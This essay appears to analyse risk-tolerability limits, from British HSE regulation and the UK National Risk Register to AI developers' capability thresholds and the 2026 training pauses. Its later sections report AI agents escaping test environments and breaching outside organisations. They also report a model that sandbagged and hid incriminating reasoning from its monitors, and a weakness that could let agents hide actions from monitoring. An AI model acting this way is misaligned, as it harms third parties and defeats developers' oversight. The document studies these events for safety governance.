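The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and inspectors will not usually ask for more protection. People tolerate risks in the middle region for the sake of the benefits, but whoever creates these risks must keep them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE gives guideline figures for one person's chance of dying in a year.

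| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999–2000 the risk of death was 1 in 14,564 for miners and quarry workers and 1 in 21,438 for construction workers, so even dangerous industries were well inside the middle region.

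HSE combined three approaches because each fails alone. A fixed right to protection can force regulators to act on unrealistic worst cases. Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on the risk a few people may have to bear. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would mean furniture factories had to be as clean as medicine factories. In the combined system, the top region protects individuals, much as a court's proportionality test does, and regulators weigh costs mainly below that region.

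### Gross disproportion

A company in the middle region can refuse a protective measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Court of Appeal set this test in 1949, in a case about whether the National Coal Board should have secured the roof and sides of a road in a mine. No court has defined "gross", and HSE has no formula for it, but its inspectors use rules of thumb. They may expect a company to spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones.

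Suppose 2,000 people live near a chemical plant that gives each of them a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying each year. On average, one of them dies every ten years. A measure that halved the risk for 20 years would save one life, worth about £1 million at HSE's 2001 value (ignoring discounting). An economist would spend no more than that. But 1 in 20,000 is close to the limit for the public, so an inspector might apply the factor of ten and require the company to spend up to £10 million.

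The same rule can change the verdict on the $20 billion measure, which costs four times what it is worth at a 1% chance of the $1 trillion loss. If a company had created the threat, it could refuse the measure under a factor of three but would have to pay under a factor of ten, which lowers the break-even probability from 4% to 0.4%. British law therefore requires more caution than the expected-loss test but much less than Cheney's rule, which multiplies the benefit by 100 in this case.

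The objection is that £10 million could save ten lives elsewhere. HSE's answer is partly that, when it decides what a railway company must spend on safety, it has no power to consider whether the health service would use the money better, since that is a question for the government. The money also belongs to the company, which would be unlikely to give it to a hospital.

Inspectors seldom need these calculations. They start from established good practice, such as fitting a guard to a machine, and a company cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. A new technology has little established good practice, so decisions about it have to depend more on cost-benefit estimates.

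### Accidents that kill many people at once

One person's risk of death doesn't show how many people could die in a single accident. If each of 1,000 neighbours of a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it each year, the plant might kill one of them every century on average, or all of them once in 100,000 years. Regulators distinguish these cases with an FN-curve, a graph of how often (F) accidents kill at least a given number of people (N). They draw a limit on the same graph and check whether the plant's curve rises above it.

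HSE fixes one point on the limit of tolerable risk by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and a political judgement about the risk there. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements.

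Extending the limit to larger accidents requires another judgement. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 500 people may happen at most once in 50,000 years. If society especially dreads large accidents, it might require the frequency to fall a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, which would limit the same accident to once in 500,000 years. The two rules agree at 50 deaths, and the difference between them grows for larger accidents.

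Public concern can override risk estimates. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare. HSE describes this as a response to societal concerns, because people expect a very high standard of care from anyone looking after the young, though a critic could call the decision probability neglect.

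### Should the same limits apply to AI?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that nobody can show an AI system is safe enough until society has decided how much risk it will accept. They want military and other safety-critical AI to meet the thresholds that already govern such systems. They follow Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the same as HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. Starr proposed this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, which weakens the claim that competition with China leaves no time for such limits. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now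 both estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it.

The case for applying a risk limit is strongest for AI with a defined job, such as controlling a reactor valve, because engineers can test how often the system fails and compare the result with the limit. For human extinction, the limit can't be used this way until there is an agreed probability. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Since extinction would kill everyone, those are also each person's annual risks. By HSE's limit for the public, AI would be tolerable on the first estimate and unacceptable on the second.

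The individual limit is also surprisingly loose for such a technology. It would allow up to a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, or about 1% a century. If HSE's 50-death limit for large accidents were extended in proportion to deaths, it would allow the loss of 8 billion people only once in 800 billion years, which is 80 million times stricter. No safety argument could establish that figure, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far higher. HSE warns that the 50-death limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam.

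HSE also says that other industries need not meet precisely its nuclear limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers in heavy industry have had trouble with the limits. To apply such limits to AI, regulators would first have to decide what counts as one activity. HSE treats all of a company's chemical units on one site as a single source of risk. If regulators assessed each AI model separately, 100 models could each have a broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million and together reach the 1 in 10,000 limit.

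Governments still need to set some limit, because without one each developer chooses how much risk the public will bear. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and claim that people who warn of existential risk are helping to weaken safety standards. That may be true of companies that cite the danger as a reason to race, but many others who fear extinction want stricter limits than Starr's.

### How the UK scores national risks

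Tolerability limits apply to a known plant with a known owner. The British government compares dangers as different as floods and cyber attacks in an internal document called the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The public version is the *National Risk Register 2026*.

Officials describe one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. Internal guidance disclosed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required a "challenging yet plausible" version of the event, supported by evidence such as intelligence reports or past cases. Using the same kind of scenario for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. They then score the scenario's impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands.

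| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario happening |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

The chance is measured over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for malicious acts, because attackers' plans change faster. An accident with a 0.06% chance each year therefore scores 2, while an attack with the same yearly chance scores 1.

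Scoring only a reasonable worst case leaves out the most extreme outcomes. In the earlier example, 1% of disasters caused a $100 trillion loss and the rest caused $1 trillion. Officials would probably exclude the $100 trillion disaster as too unlikely, which would remove about half the expected loss. Capping the impact score at 5 has a similar effect, because a catastrophe that a country could survive would get the same score as one it could not.

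*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger criticism that the NSRA leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The official guide partly supports this, but the two-year period now applies only to malicious risks. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* used five years in 2015. According to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, a later version used two years before the government restored five for non-malicious risks.

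The guide sets no minimum likelihood. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance is about 0.005% over five years, which would fit in the lowest band. But officials exclude "highly unlikely extremes" when they write each scenario and have not published a figure for how unlikely that is, so an unofficial minimum may still exist.

The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) looks beyond five years and covers 26 medium- and long-term risks, including AI. But officials define a chronic risk as a continuous problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios of losing control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2026 guide still classifies AI that way,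 though it also covers how AI could make cyber attacks faster and easier.

This matters for new technology because a loss of control might take days, and a danger that seems gradual may never get the detailed emergency scenario that officials write for a flood or a power cut. The five-year period also means that a disaster that could not happen for six years would get the lowest possible likelihood score today, even if the protection took six years to build. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton made a broader complaint to a House of Lords committee that the UK was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, because the NSRA did not capture them well.

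### The wrong pandemic

A government can rank a threat highly and still be unprepared for it. Influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the Lords committee, told the House in January 2023 that the government had placed a pandemic in the highest tier of risk but had expected flu. Its advisers had said that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By the time he spoke, about 211,000 had died (Hansard, 2023).

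The government already treated a pandemic as likely and serious, but it planned for the wrong scenario, so a better estimate of the probability would not have helped. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the plans did not anticipate people spreading the virus before or without having symptoms. Finding and isolating sick people works badly if many of those spreading the disease feel well. The researchers conclude that this made the response ineffective, which is probably too strong, since a new virus would have killed many people under any plan.

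By the expected-loss formula, a plan that covers only one kind of threat is harder to justify. Suppose half of all pandemics are influenza, and a plan halves the damage from influenza but does nothing against other diseases. If influenza and other pandemics are equally harmful, the plan removes 25% of the expected loss from pandemics instead of the 50% its designers intended, so a pandemic would have to be twice as likely to justify the plan.

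The 2026 register includes a planning scenario for "disease X", an unknown germ that makes up to half the population ill, and gives it a 5% to 25% chance within five years. The accompanying guide states that the proportion made ill could be higher or lower. It also describes preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause.

### Adding likelihood to consequence

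The British matrix keeps likelihood and impact separate, but the US Department of Homeland Security often added its 20-point likelihood score to its 80-point score for vulnerability and consequence. Three hypothetical targets show how adding the scores affects a ranking.

| Target | Vulnerability and consequence | Likelihood | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam that nobody will attack | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
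| Office that somebody might attack | 70 | 5 | 75 | 350 |
| Station that somebody will certainly attack | 54 | 20 | 74 | 1,080 |

Adding the two scores ranks the three targets in exactly the wrong order. Likelihood can contribute at most 20 points, so even an attack that is certain to happen cannot make up for a gap of more than 20 points in the other score.

Adding points can be correct if they are logarithms, so that each extra point multiplies the probability or the loss by a fixed amount. The British likelihood bands roughly follow this pattern, since each boundary is about five times the one below. But on a logarithmic scale an impossible attack would need a score of minus infinity, and no amount of vulnerability could raise the dam's ranking.

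Mueller and Stewart argue that the scoring also let the department hand out a fixed budget without finding out whether any of the projects was worth the money. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, and that alone does not justify a sea wall. When government auditors asked for a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department agreed that the study would be useful but said it would place "significant burdens" on its resources. Mueller and Stewart thought a few analysts could have done it in a year at most.

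Congress had asked the National Research Council to examine how the Department of Homeland Security analysed risk. After almost two years' work, the council's committee reported in 2010 that it had found no methods good enough to support the department's decisions, except those for natural disasters. It advised that "only low confidence should be placed in most of the risk analyses". Staff often had no record of how they had produced a result, and the committee sometimes could not tell what problem they were trying to solve. It also criticised staff for ranking risks without estimating how large any of them was. Multiplying the scores would have corrected the arithmetic in the table, but the committee considered multiplication inadequate too when terrorists can react to defences.

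The department later commissioned a new method from RAND. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, by Willis, Tighe and colleagues, describes it for the department's policy office. Having a better method is only weak evidence that the department now budgets according to risk.

### When a US agency can call a risk zero

US agencies must normally compare the costs and benefits of a major regulation before imposing it, following White House instructions called Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies should formally analyze the probabilities involved when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, and should consider a break-even calculation when they cannot put a figure on an important benefit. The Biden administration replaced that version in 2023, and President Trump ordered it reinstated in January 2025.

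In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court let an agency treat a small, uncertain risk as zero. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the environmental effects of nuclear power, it assumed that radioactive waste would never leak from permanent storage, though nobody could be sure of that. The court accepted the assumption because the commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, used the figure for a limited purpose, and overstated other releases in the same estimate. The judges also thought that courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency that had never considered the danger would have a much weaker defence.

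In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the workplace safety agency had not first shown a significant risk. The leading opinion suggested that a reasonable person might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant, but that one in a billion clearly was not. The decision concerned only one statute, but under a similar law, officials who feared an unprecedented disaster could find it easier to defend an estimate of zero risk than to prove that the danger was large enough to regulate.

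In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed adding catastrophic risks to Circular A-4, so that agencies would not need unrealistically definite proof before acting against them. Agencies would still calculate costs and benefits, but would have to explain their reasoning in words whenever the result depended on a very small chance of an enormous loss. Since the circular covers only formal rules, he also proposed that agencies keep a register of such risks, report on them every year and stop dismissing a risk merely because it fell below an arbitrary probability. These proposals would make neglect more visible, but an agency could comply with all of them and still assign a risk a probability close to zero.

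### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a four-step way to prepare for AI emergencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is. Their method adapts capability-based planning, which defence planners have long used and which starts with what a government would need to be able to do. Like robust decision-making, it follows the principle that a plan should work in many different futures.

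1. Build a library of varied scenarios. They cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks, and vary three either/or features within each group. For loss of control, one feature is whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves.
2. List capabilities as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power".
3. Rate every capability in every scenario. Raters first answer yes or no to whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
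4. Choose a decision rule, and count the scenarios in which each capability passes.

One example is an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone would have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. They can discover that nobody has this power without knowing how likely the scenario is.

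The outcome of the last step depends on the decision rule. Suppose a shutdown is the only way to stop the model but would do lasting harm to hospitals that use the same data centre. The power to order it would fail a "no-regret" rule, which accepts only capabilities that help without severe side effects. It would still pass a rule that requires only that a capability be effective and have no substitute.

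In a pilot study, the team rated 13 of their 65 capabilities. Bringing the relevant institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start there before deciding how cautious to be. The order changed when the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome. Bringing institutions together then passed in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for stopping a deployed system. These results are tentative because at most two people, all from the team, rated each capability.

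Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government that acquired only half of them could achieve almost nothing. Even if it had all 12 and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole response would succeed only 28% of the time. If each had a 99% chance, the response would succeed 89% of the time.

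A method that ignores likelihood and counts every scenario equally in effect treats them all as equally likely. Whoever writes the scenario library therefore influences what the government buys. The US government once based a national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this bias by choosing the scenario features in advance, but when several scenarios fit the same combination of features, they pick the more severe.

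The method's main weakness is that it cannot show how much of a capability is enough. A shutdown capability could be one official with a list of telephone numbers, or a permanent force with its own engineers and laboratories. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rank capabilities but do not set budgets. Suppose the permanent force would cost $200 million a year and halve the loss from a $1 trillion disaster. It would be worth buying if the chance of that disaster was above 0.04% a year, or 1 in 2,500. An official who considered the risk much smaller might still pay for the telephone list, but to choose between the two she needs an estimate of the disaster's probability, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

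## How AI developers decide when a possible danger requires action

AI developers have no verifiable estimate of the probability that a new model will cause a disaster. The largest developers have tried to work around this problem by tying their safeguards to what a model can do, which they can at least test. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023, when METR, which tests AI systems, proposed it and a company first tried it.

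### From a feared harm to a decision

The frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, under which a developer takes a protective measure if a specified danger sign appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains them with the example of a model that could act as an expert adviser to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. A developer would go through five steps.

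1. Name the harm. Many more people could make such weapons if an expert guided them.
2. Choose a capability threshold. Here it is the ability to guide a malicious person until he has a substantial chance of success.
3. Test whether the model has that ability, or is close to it.
4. Set the safeguards. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
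5. Proceed or stop. A developer that cannot provide the safeguards should not release the model or even store it, so it would probably have to pause development as the threshold came near.

People who disagree about when this ability will arrive can still agree on the commitment. Those who think it will never arrive expect the commitment to require little more than the tests.

Testing is the hardest step. The ideal experiment would compare how many weapons novices made with basic equipment and the model against how many they made with the equipment alone, but nobody could run it safely. Researchers can instead use a harmless substitute for the weapon, or have a human expert stand in for the model to learn where novices most need help. Both methods take time, so developers mostly test the model on easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks is unlikely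 to be a good adviser on weapons, but passing them doesn't show that it would be.

Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability. Every model that has it passes an easy test for it, and so do 30% of the others. A model that fails is therefore harmless, and one that passes has a 27% chance of being dangerous. If models improve until 90% of the harmless ones pass too, a pass raises the chance only from 10% to 11%. The developer then has to build a harder test or acknowledge that it doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

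### Capability thresholds and limits on risk

British regulators limit the risk itself, such as a neighbour's chance of dying in an accident at a chemical plant. A capability threshold is only a substitute for a limit of that kind. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempted attack succeeds from 0.1% to 1%. With ten attempts a year, it causes about one extra success every 11 years. With one attempt every ten years, it causes about one every 1,100 years. The risk differs by a factor of 100 even though the model's ability is the same.

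Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of borrowing terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case", and changing what they mean. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Judging whether a system is acceptably safe requires a limit on risk, which a capability threshold does not supply. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

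The case for capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model's abilities before release, whereas the risk also depends on how many people will attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide when to examine a model more closely, but a poor guide to how much protection is justified.

### How much doubt justifies acting

A developer that is unsure about a model can make two mistakes. In a false alarm, it protects against a danger that isn't there, and pays for delays, engineering and customers it wrongly turned away. In a miss, it fails to protect against a real danger. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* is the cost of a miss and *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means that

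*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This is the break-even probability in another form, if *M* is the harm the safeguard would have prevented minus the safeguard's cost. The table uses invented figures and assumes a miss costs $10 billion in each case.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Chance of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous questions | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Release the model to a few customers only | $500 million | 4.8% |
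| Stop all training for several months | $10 billion | 50% |

At a 5% chance of danger, the developer should filter questions and restrict the release but continue training, because different safeguards are justified at different levels of doubt.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does. But a developer that cannot prove safety can still go ahead once it has added particular safeguards.

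Taken literally, "cannot rule out" sets no minimum probability, because no test can exclude a danger completely. A 0.01% chance would then count as much as a 50% chance, which is the mistake in Cheney's one per cent doctrine. This mistake matters little when the response is a narrow filter, but it would matter a great deal if the response were to stop all training.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic first used the standard this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined that the model needed them and had concluded that its previous model did not, but prepared them because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

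The measures were narrow. Programs called classifiers screened questions and answers, and were meant to block extended help with weapons but not single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. If the weights were 1,000 gigabytes and only ten gigabytes could leave each day, stealing them would take 100 days. Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing costs and admitted that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions.

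With costs that low, a small chance of danger was enough to justify the safeguards, and the company gained practice in running them. It also said it might remove them if it later found that the model was below the threshold. But if nobody determines whether the model is below the threshold, the cost of a false alarm keeps growing. A filter that costs $50 million a year costs $250 million over five years, which raises the minimum chance of danger needed to justify it from 0.5% to 2.4%.

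OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The company treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the second-highest level in its framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming new models could pose a "High" risk. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, became the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

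### GPT-6 Astra

The level above "High" is "Critical". In cybersecurity, it describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests completed over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored every use in which the model could act on its own.

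OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

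Acting before it was certain turned out to be the right choice for OpenAI in this case. If it had waited, it would have spent those 25 days developing a "Critical" model under weaker security. One success does not show that the standard works well in general, since a rule that flagged every model would have flagged Astra too.

The rating delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI said they could also interrupt defensive work. If a safeguard keeps an engineer from finding a flaw before a criminal does, it increases the risk it is meant to reduce.

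In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of working, independent of the others, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. It also has other defences, such as classifiers and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts.

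### The 2026 incidents and the pauses

The danger that became real in 2026 came from the companies' own AI systems. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped an isolated test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

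OpenAI described its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Heath reported it the same day in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the second pause. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed the model among those the company was holding back.

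| | First pause | Second pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The July incident and early signs that Astra was "Critical" | A research model had reached the internet | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | The public release |
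| Duration | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days, to 1 October | Still held back on 18 November |
| Cost | "Great cost and delays" to research | Lost ground to competitors | Delayed sales |
| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of good behaviour | Repairing the flaws that a search for escape routes found | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

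OpenAI also deactivated another unreleased model that had played a key part in the July incident, according to Fortune (2026).

After July, the threat was no longer unlikely. OpenAI knew that its agents could get out of a test and do damage, so even a modest chance of a repeat justified a few weeks' delay. The company also accepted the continuing expense of new monitoring, which it estimated uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If that activity cost $1 billion a year, the monitoring would cost $200 million, and would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by two percentage points.

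The first pause did not solve the problem. Another model reached the internet in September, after OpenAI had introduced stricter network controls. The company used the second pause, which lasted 11 days, to look for remaining weaknesses. Teams of agents tried to escape from its research systems and found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Because of what it learned, the company repaired the flaws, and by November it was training its most advanced models without live internet access.

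In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic decided on the delay independently of any security incident. If so, no sign of danger triggered the delay, and its value depends on how the company used the six weeks.

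### Moving the threshold

Critics of these frameworks most often object that the company that stands to profit from a model also decides what counts as dangerous, and can change that definition. Mengesha and colleagues add that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 was released contained no public definition of ASL-4, though the company said it had ruled out that the model needed that level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had therefore not broken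 its current policy, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can drop in its next revision.

OpenAI's rules have changed too. Under its earlier framework, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "Medium" or below, and develop it further only if it scored "High" or below. In 2026 it released Astra, which was rated "Critical". The rules changed less than these ratings suggest, because the earlier scores took safeguards into account, whereas Astra's rating describes what it can do without them. With good enough safeguards, Astra might have passed under either version. But someone who remembered only that "Critical" meant development had to stop would not have expected its release.

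*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a list of danger signs written in 2020 would have included a model that behaves deceptively or only pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The post calls for companies to pause as if they had promised in 2020 to do so when these signs appeared.

Developers defend such revisions by saying that early thresholds were guesses. METR notes that companies expected to update their policies as they learned more about the risks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that releasing policies early and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough. A company that could never correct a threshold would have good reason not to publish one. Some of the signs from 2020 may also have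 proved less alarming than they sounded, for example if a model deceives people only in artificial tests. A revision made long before any model approaches the threshold is more likely to be motivated by new knowledge than one made when the threshold is delaying a finished product.

### Promises under competition

In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

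A serious argument for the change is that, as in Tan's model of a race, a careful company that stops may let a careless one go first. But the exception applies exactly when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Every company in a close race could also claim the exception at once.

The longer American developers pause, the more of their lead over Chinese developers they lose. In the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, recorded after the July incident, Anthropic's head of national security policy estimated that lead at six to nine months, and his counterpart at OpenAI estimated it at about six. OpenAI's 11-day pause would equal about 6% of a six-month lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay almost a quarter. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason to refuse a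 short pause, but a stronger reason to refuse a year-long one. American companies have much smaller leads over one another. OpenAI has complained that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

Mengesha and colleagues write that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. The events of 2026 only partly support this claim, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work while rivals could continue. But OpenAI's pauses were short and followed embarrassing failures, so they are weak evidence that a company would accept a long delay because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

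### Dangers the tests can miss

An if-then commitment fails if the test does not detect the danger, which may happen because the testers don't know how to get the best performance from a model. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 5% of dangerous models fail the easy test for this reason. A model that fails the test then still has a 0.8% chance of being dangerous. This is above the 0.5% at which the filter in the table was worth buying, so the developer should keep the filter even for models that fail.

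A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without the monitors noticing when testers told it to. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall.

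One of its tests gave the models hacking tasks so hard that they might attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but it does not show that Astra's true rate is zero. If the test had 300 cases, for example, finding no attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and a company may run many thousands of such tasks.

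The July incident exposed a gap in the frameworks. They concentrated on what a model might do after release, but the harm occurred while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI says the safeguards it used in its products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied its monitoring to every training run and test in which models used tools. The company now says it needs an approach beyond its Preparedness Framework.

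### Outside checks and shared limits

Outside evaluators can look for what a company has missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily see only what it lets them see and cannot order it to do anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Evaluators who are present during training could catch problems that a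 review before release would miss.

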